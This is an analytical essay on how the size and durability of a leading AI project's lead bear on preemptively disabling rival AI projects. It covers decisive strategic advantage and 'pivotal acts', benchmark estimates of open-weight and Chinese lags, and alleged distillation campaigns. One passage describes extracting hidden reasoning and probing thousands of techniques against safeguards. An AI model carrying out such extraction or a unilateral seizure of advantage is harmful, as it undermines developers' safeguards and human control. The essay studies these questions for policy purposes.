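# How the size and durability of a leading AI project's lead bear on the need for preemption

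## What a lead is and why it raises the question of preemption

A small number of companies and state programs build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. The developer with the most capable system at any given time is the leading project, and all other developers are followers. Many researchers worry about systems that are better than people at most kinds of thinking but are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend. Such a system could do harm on the scale of a major war, and some of these researchers think it could kill everyone.

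Suppose the leading project builds a system of that strength first, and its staff believe the system is aligned. Even if they are right, they have aligned only one system. The followers are still working, some with less care, and one of them may soon build a dangerous system.

The leader can use its AI to help the world protect itself while it is ahead, or it can try to negotiate. It can also turn to preemption, which means forcibly stopping or disabling another party's AI project or system before it can do the harm the leader fears. The choice depends heavily on how long the leader will stay ahead and how long the world needs to prepare for the followers.

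### Several things called a lead

"Six months ahead" can mean more than one thing. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of how two rival powers might agree to pause AI development, Gan (2026) distinguishes three measures of a lead. The capability gap is the distance between leader and follower on some scale of ability. The calendar lead is the time since the leader first reached the follower's current capability. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's current capability if the leader stopped today.

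Catch-up time can be much longer than the calendar lead. In Gan's main scenario the follower trails by six months but takes twelve to draw level with a leader that halts. Part of the follower's progress comes from learning what the leader has already found out, and as the gap closes there is less left to learn. (Gan took both figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Nobody measured them.)

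A research lead is the amount of research progress that separates the leader from a follower, regardless of how long that progress took. The difference between a research lead and a calendar lead matters once AI systems do much of the research. If the leader's AI does a year's worth of research in a month, a follower one month behind on the calendar is a year behind in research.

A lead also has durability, which is how long it lasts. Followers can catch up through their own research and through diffusion, the spread of a leader's capabilities to others by any route. A follower can read the leader's papers, hire its staff, or use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download.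 A thief who obtains a leader's weights may wipe out a two-year lead overnight.

A calendar lead describes the past. A leader deciding what to do about its followers needs to forecast how long its lead will last, which is much harder than measuring the lead it has had so far.

### Lead against defense time

Defense time runs from when somebody has a capability to when protections against its hostile use are in place across society. It is long because protections take time to spread. An AI that finds flaws in software may write the repairs the same afternoon, but the defense is complete only when hospitals, banks and power companies have installed them.

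Let L be the time from when the leader first has a system that would be dangerous if it were misaligned until the first careless follower has one too. Let D be the defense time, measured from the same starting point. If L is at least as long as D, the leader can wait, because the defenses will be in place by the time the follower has its system. If L is shorter, the world is exposed for D − L. For example, if the lead lasts six months and the defenses take two years (invented numbers), the exposure lasts eighteen months. A leader who foresees this exposure must act, bargain or accept the risk.

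A leader that waits still has some control over both quantities. It can lengthen L by securing its model weights better and shorten D by putting its AI to work on defenses.

There may also be no finite D. That depends on the offense-defense balance, meaning how easy it is to do damage compared with preventing it. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), Byrnes expects that well-behaved AGIs (AIs that can do most intellectual work about as well as people) would often fail to stop bad ones, because attack may be easier than defense and because people may not trust even a good AGI with the powers that defense requires. If so, a longer lead only postpones the problem. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, is more optimistic in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a reply to a scenario in which a hostile AI transforms the world economy within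 a few years. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by then. This is a good objection to anyone who assumes that attackers can build very fast and defenders can't. It doesn't settle whether governments and landlords would let the defenders build that fast.

Arriving first does not by itself shorten the exposure. In one version of Gan's model, two countries pause for 24 months, continue their safety research, and then resume. If the first country to reach the end of the race ends the danger from both programs by doing so, "for example through a defensive intervention", the modelled chance of catastrophe is 7 percent. If the follower's program continues to generate risk until it too reaches the end, the chance is 79 percent. Neither number is worth much as a forecast, because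 the model assumes a 75 percent risk for a single unrestrained program. But the two numbers differ only because of an assumption about what happens to the follower after the leader wins, and Gan states that the model does not supply that assumption.

The leader might bargain for the follower's restraint by offering a share of the benefits or help with safety. The standard worry is a commitment problem, in which the bargain fails because the side that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later.

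### Preemption and prevention

Scholars of international relations would object to the word "preemption" for most of what AI writers have in mind. *The Implications of Preemptive and Preventive War Doctrines* (Gray, 2007), a monograph for the US Army War College, defines preemption as striking first against an attack that is under way or very credibly imminent. The enemy has already decided on war, and only who strikes first remains undecided. Preventive war is a war of choice, which a state starts because it fears what the balance of power will look like later if it does nothing now. Gray also describes precautionary war, in which a state has no firm belief that a threat is growing but attacks in case one appears.

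Lawyers and officials have long blurred the line between preemption and prevention. In 1842 the American statesman Daniel Webster accepted anticipatory force only against a threat so close that it left no time for anything else. In 1914 Elihu Root would have allowed such force early enough for a state to take precautions, which in Gray's view amounts to prevention. George W. Bush said in 2002 that the United States would act "preemptively" even if the time and place of an enemy's attack were uncertain.

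Writers on AI mostly use "preemption" for both preemption and prevention, but the cases they discuss are closer to prevention. A follower that is training a large model has not decided to attack anyone, and its staff may believe the model will be safe. The leader fears an accident, at an unknown date, from a system that may not exist yet. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) therefore uses the term "preventive war" when discussing whether a state would strike a rival's AI program.

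The AI usage of "preemption" fits better with a dissenting view. In *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention*, the philosopher Ezekiel Vergara argues that certainty, rather than imminence, separates preemptive war from preventive war. On this view, a strike against a harm that is two years off but certain to come counts as preemption. This helps only a leader who is certain of the harm, and it is hard to be confident that a rival's unfinished system will be both misaligned and catastrophic.

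The distinction between preemption and prevention matters because prevention carries a heavier burden of proof. Gray considers preemption uncontroversial. He also defends preventive war, but only as a rare expedient and under four conditions: the danger must be too great to tolerate, other instruments must be expected to fail, the benefits must far exceed the costs, and military success must be highly probable. For an AI leader, whether other instruments can be expected to fail depends largely on how L compares with D, while whether military success is probable is a separate question.

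### Whether preemption would work

A short lead gives a leader a motive for preemption. It does not give it the means. Crossing the two conditions yields four cases.

| | Preemption would probably succeed | Preemption would probably fail or escalate |
|---|---|---|
| **The lead outlasts defense time** | The leader can wait. Force adds little, except as insurance against a bad estimate. | The leader can wait, and has no fallback if the defenses run late. |
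| **The lead ends before the defenses are ready** | The leader has a real choice between force, a bargain and a period of exposure. | A bargain or exposure is all that remains. A failed attempt adds a conflict to the original danger. |

Most of the argument about preemption concerns the bottom row, and the bottom left cell, where the leader has little time but is overwhelmingly strong, may contain few cases. A leader with little time usually has rivals close behind, and close rivals are hard to disable. It could be overwhelmingly strong only if a lead of a few months made it far more capable than its rivals. That could happen in a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it in a short time. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that in a slow takeoff, by contrast, an early AGI would have no exotic weapons. It would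 have to break into rival projects' software and then monitor the world to prevent new projects, and such a weak attempt could fail or lead to nuclear war.

Rendall and colleagues have similar doubts about states. Cyberattacks might not end a rival's program, and strikes on data centers would require the United States or China to attack a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. But they think a government that could see its rival's AI improving itself at great speed might take that risk, as Washington risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962.

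The cases can also change over time. If a leader waits to see how the defenses develop, the followers may become harder to stop, and the leader could lose the option of using force.

### Where the question came from

The usual framing of the problem comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom asked whether the leading AI project would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to impose its will on all rivals and stay dominant. He argued that a lead of months might be enough if the final advance to superintelligence was fast, and that the winner could then block every competing project.

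Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), treated this possibility as almost a duty. His term for it was "pivotal act". According to *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, the term's formal definition is very broad, covering "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later", and most people picked the term up from context after MIRI published a set of conversations in 2021. In practice it has come to mean an act that stops everybody else from building a lethal AI.

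Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) argues bluntly that nobody can solve the problem by declining to build AGI, because the chips are everywhere and the algorithms keep improving. He expects that two years after one actor can destroy the world, five others will be able to. Building only a weak, safe system would not help either, because the next developer could still build a strong one. He concludes that the first project with an aligned AGI must use it, while few others have one, to do something large enough to stop the rest. His example is to "burn all GPUs", the chips AI runs on. He says he does not advocate this and offers it as a slight overestimate of the power required. He also argues that no weak act would be enough, and that any system able to perform a strong one could kill everyone if its alignment failed.

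In the terms used above, Yudkowsky puts L between six months and three years and treats D as out of reach. The essay asserts the figures for L without deriving them. If they are wrong by a factor of five, or if ordinary defenses can work, the conclusion loses most of its support.

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, disputed the last step in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He grants that AGI could cause extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe system. But he denies that the first developer should therefore attack the others, whether by hacking, sabotaging hardware or making threats. He argues that a company will develop startling capabilities on its way to AGI, and can show them to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger and who can then help bring in regulation. He accepts that humanity should have some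 means of destroying hardware in an emergency, but objects to AI developers planning to build and use it themselves. This seems right about who should decide, but his approach also takes time, because the demonstrations must persuade governments, and the governments must act, before the other projects catch up.

Another objection is that there will be no lone frontrunner. According to *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expected a future "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". People who cite Christiano infer that growth will be continuous and spread over many projects, which will trade technology and steal it from one another. They also infer that the leader will always have a rival only slightly weaker, and that coalitions will form to hold the leader in check. In such a world, no project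 could carry out a pivotal act or be the only one able to work on defenses.

Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's slogan but rejected the inference. A project that keeps its discoveries secret can draw on everyone else's published work as well as its own, so it can pull ahead without inventing more than the rest of the world. Based on historical analogies, which he admitted were only one kind of argument, he gave at least a 30 percent chance that a single project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage if it chose to. He suggested that a project with an aligned AI might use this advantage to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorized AGI projects, rather than to rule.

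## How large AI leads are now and how they are measured

Nobody can measure L directly, because it concerns systems that may not exist yet. Researchers instead test current models and estimate how far the followers trail. Judging by evidence from 2026, the top two laboratories are usually weeks apart, and the best Chinese and open-weight models are roughly four to seven months behind the best American ones. These estimates depend heavily on the method, and nearly all describe models that companies have already announced.

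### Three gaps

People who talk about "the lead" may mean the gap between the two best laboratories, which are both American at present. Or they may mean the gap between the best American model and the best Chinese one, or between closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves, and open-weight models.

The Chinese gap and the open-weight gap are different measures, though commentators often conflate them because Chinese companies publish the weights of most of their best models. A single release, such as GLM-5.2 from the Beijing company Z.ai, can determine the size of both gaps. But OpenAI and Google have also published weights, and Alibaba sells access to some of its Qwen models without publishing theirs. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, the open-weight gap would start to widen without any change in the Chinese gap.

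According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, China's best models score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months.

### Lag by release date

The most common method measures a lead by comparing when models reached the same test score. If a follower's model was released on date D, and T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as well, the lag is D − T. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied this formula to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability). Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, level with a GPT-5.4 model that OpenAI had released 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model that day, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored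 60. The 3.4 months are a calendar lead in the sense used above, and they don't show how long Z.ai would need to gain the remaining nine points.

An open model's lag is also smallest on release day and then grows for a while. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who works on language models, tracks open-weight releases against one fixed version of an index, so that scoring changes don't affect the comparison. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a second-hand summary of his results in Japanese, reports that most open models were two to six months behind on release. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind on release. On December 3, 2026, it was still the best open model, but its lag had grown to 93 days.

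Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, avoids the release-day problem by averaging over every day in a period. It uses its own Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which also combines many benchmarks. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch took the best open model and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To test significance, it recalculated all the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. Epoch treated the open model as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5 percent of them.

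Epoch AI found that open models lagged by an average of four months under a lenient rule that resolved nearly all uncertainty in their favor. When Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the lag was six months. Epoch had earlier found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because the later period is so short that one delayed release could account for it.

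### Turning points into time

Epoch also reports that the gap averaged 8 index points over the same months of 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 11. For scale, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on the index.

To convert points into time, divide by the speed at which the best score is rising. At 14 points a year, a gap of two points is 2/14 of a year, or about 52 days: a little over seven weeks. (Epoch's scores rose at about 13 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out in April 2026, so 14 is a reasonable rate to assume.)

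Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on April 16, 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 a week later. Epoch AI scores them at 156.2 and 158.2. Converting that difference into time at the ordinary rate of progress puts OpenAI about seven weeks ahead. The D − T method gives a similar answer, because Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 156.6 eight weeks before Opus 4.7 appeared. The one-week gap between releases mostly reflects when the two companies chose to publish. Even the seven-week estimate doesn't predict when Anthropic would catch up, since Anthropic may already have had a better model in training.

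A two-point gap is also well within the margin of error. Epoch's interval for GPT-5.5 runs from 155.4 to 165.8, which is about nine months of progress at 14 points a year. Some of the error affects both models alike, so the difference between them is less uncertain than either score, but it would still be reckless to base a decision about using force on that difference.

The same arithmetic casts doubt on the four-month figure for open models, since a gap of eight points at 14 points a year is a lag of almost seven months. The lenient rule gives close to the smallest lag consistent with the data, so a leader who wants a best estimate should probably use the stricter rule's six months.

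The gaps between the top laboratories are so small that it is often unclear which project is leading. On Epoch's scores, Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed GPT-5 in November 2025. OpenAI retook first place 23 days later with GPT-5.2, lost it to Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, and regained it within two weeks with GPT-5.4 Pro. In each of the last three changes, the new leader was ahead by about one point or less.

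### Lag on one dangerous skill

A follower may be stronger in the one area that a leader fears than a general index suggests. Hacking is the best-measured example. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. It also tested models on simulated company networks. The main simulation requires 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

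GLM-5.2, released that June, did about as well on the narrow tasks as the best closed models of four months earlier. On the simulated network it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. These two results give AISI's range of four to seven months. AISI gives less weight to the network tests, because it has few of them and because a model may stall through poor long-range planning rather than poor hacking. In AISI's unpublished tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the range was six to ten months. An earlier estimate of the general gap, in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, was four to eight months and relied on other people's data.

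The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI ran the model on its own servers. It then used a statistical method to estimate the ability of GLM-5.2 and other models from which tasks each one solved and how hard those tasks were. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in overall ability and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in hacking.

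So for a single model there are five published lags:

| Yardstick | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Narrow hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Combined hacking tests (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Overall ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

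The shortest is half the longest. No one made a mistake; the tests simply measure different things.

AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post by Anthropic staff, reports that the model can build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that on a test built from flaws in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 produced a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. GLM-5.3 therefore nearly matched Mythos Preview on this test after about four months. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has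 a reason to stress how dangerous an unguarded rival model is.

Epoch's index of hacking tests, a broader measure, gives a longer lag. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) placed GLM-5.3 where closed models had stood on that index six to seven months earlier. Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, beat GLM-5.2 in a joint AISI and CAISI test but fell far short of the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A trend is hard to extract from these results. AISI's numbers suggest that the hacking gap narrowed up to the summer of 2026 (a later section deals with why followers catch up), but Epoch's October figure gives no sign that it has kept narrowing.

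Other skills have had less attention. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, reports a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. It also reports that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best AI systems within a year.

### Errors in both directions

Some developers train their models with public benchmarks in mind, which raises the models' scores more than their ability. Open-weight models do worse on private tests, so Epoch suspects that their developers do this more aggressively. *How far behind are open models*, an essay on LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If that holds generally, a four-month lag on public benchmarks means an actual lag of seven or eight months. The essay also notes that people who run private tests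 often use outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and poor hosting may make open models look worse than they are.

CAISI's results support the suspicion and avoid the hosting problem. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability lay between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On a public software benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 87 percent. On an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 and Opus 4.8 scored 61, and GLM-5.2 fell well below even the older Opus 4.6. On three sets of competition mathematics for high-school students, GLM-5.2 was within three points of every American model, sometimes ahead and sometimes behind. All the models scored above 94 percent, so these tests can show little difference between them.

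This is a reason to ignore gaps stated as a percentage of a score. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* gives an estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence based on a benchmark called LiveBench, where the Chinese company DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4. In late November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the Artificial Analysis index had the leading Chinese model at 47 and the leading American one at 65, which is 28 percent lower. Neither percentage converts into months without knowing how fast scores on that test rise. (The nine-month Chinese lag in the same article is a projection, based on tighter controls on chips and distillation.)

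Memorized answers are another source of error. The security firm Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), code memorized in training played some part in about 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Closed models also use memorized code, so the scores of both open and closed models are inflated, and the effect on the gap between them is unknown.

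Tests can also underestimate a follower's model. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. CAISI found that scores on the mathematics tests fell by 5 to 10 percent when its staff left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

The hardest problem is that companies test and use models before releasing them, and sometimes never release them. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders at first. Epoch can't score a model without enough public results. It lists unreleased models as one reason its estimate of the lag may be too short, but it doesn't estimate how far ahead those models are.

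The direction of the error depends on who holds models back for longer. Suppose the leader waits *a* months between finishing a model and releasing it, and the follower waits *b* months. Then

real lag = public lag + *a* − *b*.

With a public lag of five months, if the leader waits four months to release a model and the follower waits one, the real lag is eight months. If the two delays are reversed, it is two months. (These delays are hypothetical.) A state program that publishes nothing has no public lag to measure, so it could be ahead of the public leader or behind it by any amount.

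### Which gap matters for preemption

The lead, L, ends when the first careless follower has a dangerous system. It should therefore be measured against the fastest developer who would be careless, by comparing the systems each side actually has in its laboratories. An average over all followers would give the wrong figure, as would the distance to the runner-up if the runner-up is careful.

The measured lag must also be in the ability that makes the system dangerous. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical model of when to publish a risky AI system, uses a separate clock for each actor and each capability, which stops when that actor can first use an adequate substitute. A model might be an adequate substitute for finding software flaws but useless for carrying out a whole intrusion unaided. If the concern is hacking, the AISI and CAISI results measure the relevant lag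 almost directly. If the concern is a misaligned superintelligence, a follower's ability to do AI research probably matters more, and the hacking lag is only a rough proxy for the lag in that ability.

The three gaps also call for different responses. An American leader worried about the American runner-up can ask Washington to regulate it. American law can't restrain a Chinese program, so force comes up as an option, which is why the Chinese gap bears most directly on preemption between states. As AISI points out, nobody can recall published weights, so any attempt to stop an open-weight model has to come before its release.

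All of these measurements are calendar lags, and catch-up time can be much longer. A leader that wants to know how long it could safely pause would have to estimate catch-up time separately.

Even a perfect measurement of the lead would not show how large a lead is enough. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has written that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. Some proposals call for a lead of 12 to 24 months, two to four times the lead that 80,000 Hours reports. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough. No one had a clear answer, and the policies they favored implied that a larger lead was always better.

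## How followers close the gap by copying, distillation and open release

Although American export controls limit the chips Chinese developers can buy, their best models trail the best American ones by only months. One reason is that a follower doesn't have to repeat all of the leader's work. How long a lead lasts depends partly on how much of that work the leader can keep to itself.

### Papers, people and proof that it works

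A published paper gives a follower a method for building and training a model, but not the data, chips or engineering skill. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and a year later OpenAI had built its first GPT model on it. A leader can limit this copying by keeping its methods secret, as OpenAI did in 2023 when it disclosed neither the size of GPT-4 nor how it had trained the model. Secrecy can also hurt defenders. Commey cites work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe on whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. The answer depends largely on whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, and on whether defenders can absorb it and deploy a fix.

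People who change jobs know things the papers leave out, such as which experiments failed and how to rescue a training run that is going wrong, and they can share this as soon as they start work. Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI. A leader can pay its staff to stay, or divide the work so that few people know all of it, though that slows research. The law helps mainly with stolen documents. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 on charges of taking AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. But California, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, bans most contracts that would stop an employee from joining a competitor.

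A follower also gains from knowing that something works. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning but said publicly that more thinking time gave better answers, which showed competitors that the idea was worth funding. Four months later DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, with its weights. OpenAI has complained since early 2025 that others distill its models, so this example isn't clean evidence for any single channel. To keep such knowledge from followers, a leader would have to hide the system's existence, which is hard while selling it or raising money on it. That secrecy would also rule out Critch's plan to show startling capabilities to influential outsiders, unless they all kept the secret.

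### How distillation works

In distillation, a follower trains its own model, the "student", to imitate a stronger model, the "teacher". The follower writes prompts for the skills it wants, often thousands of variations on one kind of task, and sends them to the teacher through the interface that paying customers use. It saves the answers, discards the bad ones, and trains the student on the rest.

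Suppose the teacher answers a prompt *x* with the words *y*₁, *y*₂, … *y*ₙ. Training adjusts the student's weights to make this sum as large as possible:

log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) + log *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log *p*(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₙ₋₁)

Here *p* is the probability the student assigns to each word, given the prompt and the words before it. The student becomes steadily more likely to produce the text the teacher would have produced.

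Copying a narrow skill may not take much data. Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*, a Romanian-language article about a Reuters investigation, reports that in 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and used a smaller OpenAI model to translate and process them into 10,750 bilingual examples. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on those examples.

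Followers especially want the teacher's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, because it shows how to reach the answer. Anthropic therefore withholds the raw reasoning of its Claude models and returns a coded reference to it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek recovered the reasoning by giving Claude the reference in a new session. Another developer allegedly tested more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, and built a larger campaign on the few that succeeded.

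The teacher can also grade answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude do this using a rubric. Such grades can be used for reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts a task many times and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A student trained this way can find answers the teacher never gave.

Distillation works best for skills that a follower can exercise with many similar prompts, such as coding, tool use and logical reasoning. Anthropic says that in its experiments, student models gained a lot from fewer exchanges than the alleged campaigns collected. It also says that better reasoning raises a student model's ability in dangerous areas of biology and hacking, even when the collected text hardly touches on them. If that is right, a leader can't keep those abilities from followers just by having its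 model refuse questions about weapons.

A distilled model doesn't inherit its teacher's safeguards. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, cites a CAISI finding that a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for American models. The finding fits the claim but doesn't prove it, since a model that was never trained to refuse would give the same result even without distillation.

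The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carries the Reuters investigation, reports that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. Pure imitation also gives a student model nothing to learn from beyond its teacher's level. It can bring a follower close to the leader, but the follower needs its own research to overtake.

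A follower that relies on distillation has to keep repeating it to keep up, because a student model trained on an older model's outputs doesn't learn the newer one's skills. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during an alleged distillation campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Collecting outputs can therefore start almost at once, but training and testing the student take longer.

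### The campaigns alleged in 2026

Anthropic has made the most detailed accusations. In February it accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September it said it had since disrupted campaigns by seven. The main figures, all Anthropic's own claims, are these:

| Accused developer | Campaign | Exchanges claimed |
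|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February disclosure | over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | February disclosure | over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February disclosure | over 13 million |
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |

In June Anthropic had also told American lawmakers that Alibaba conducted 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. Those dates overlap with the period covered by the later Alibaba figure, so adding the two figures could count some exchanges twice.

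Anthropic says that some of the exchanges began as customer requests rather than prompts written for training. Moonshot allegedly forwarded its customers' requests to Claude in secret, presented Claude's replies as the work of its own Kimi model, and kept some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period it allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts. DeepSeek allegedly did much the same. Alibaba is also said to have used Claude as a research assistant, to help build training environments and study model designs. Access can therefore give a follower labor from the leader's model as well as text to train on.

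Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, allegedly used 273 accounts over ten days to collect reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says at least part of this happened in June, about two months before Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which has much stronger hacking skills. The timing alone doesn't show where those skills came from.

OpenAI made a similar accusation on September 30. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, the company said it had disrupted a campaign dating back to July to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It found related activity across more than 15,000 users and linked a core group to Moonshot. Moonshot has previously denied developing its models through distillation. TechRadar reports that the Chinese Embassy in Washington had earlier rejected such accusations, saying that Beijing attaches great importance to protecting intellectual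 property.

Chinese developers probably queried American models on a large scale. Anthropic says it matched technical data from the accounts to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and American intelligence agencies have since made similar accusations, but no independent party has published the server logs. The evidence on how much the practice contributed to Chinese progress is much weaker. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) cautions that the disclosures don't quantify distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. Chinese industry sources told Reuters that better algorithms and model designs also contributed.

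Anthropic has a stake in the answer because it supports export controls on chips. It argues that Chinese progress doesn't show the controls have failed, since that progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. In its policy paper, it claims that stopping both distillation and the evasion of chip controls might secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. The estimate covers both measures, so it doesn't show what stopping distillation alone would gain.

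A better test would be to cut off the distillers and see whether the lag grows. Anthropic said that, on early evidence, new defenses reduced the data distillers collected by 90 to 99 percent. But reporting suggests that DeepSeek and Moonshot then turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and used its outputs to train new models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro. IBTimes UK notes that the Astra report rests on anonymous sources and that no public technical evidence confirms it. If the report is true, one company's defenses can't show how followers would fare without a model to distill.

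### Attempts to stop distillation

In April 2026 the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns. It promised to share information with companies, help develop best practices and explore ways of holding foreign actors accountable. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill against distillation. In July, American officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. The Chinese side called distillation a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. On July 23 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions would be "on the table" for covert campaigns that amounted to theft.

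The NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory on September 8. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that they named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said the companies had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) since 2024. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Within days, China warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

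Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubts that such measures will work. Students, programmers and professors in China also want American models, and a gray market supplies them at 70 to 90 percent below official prices. Middlemen create accounts in bulk, forge identity documents and, if necessary, recruit people in poor countries to pass identity checks in person. Some sell logs of their customers' conversations to model developers, who thus get training data without querying the models themselves. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, also considers the sale of such logs harder to stop than direct collection.

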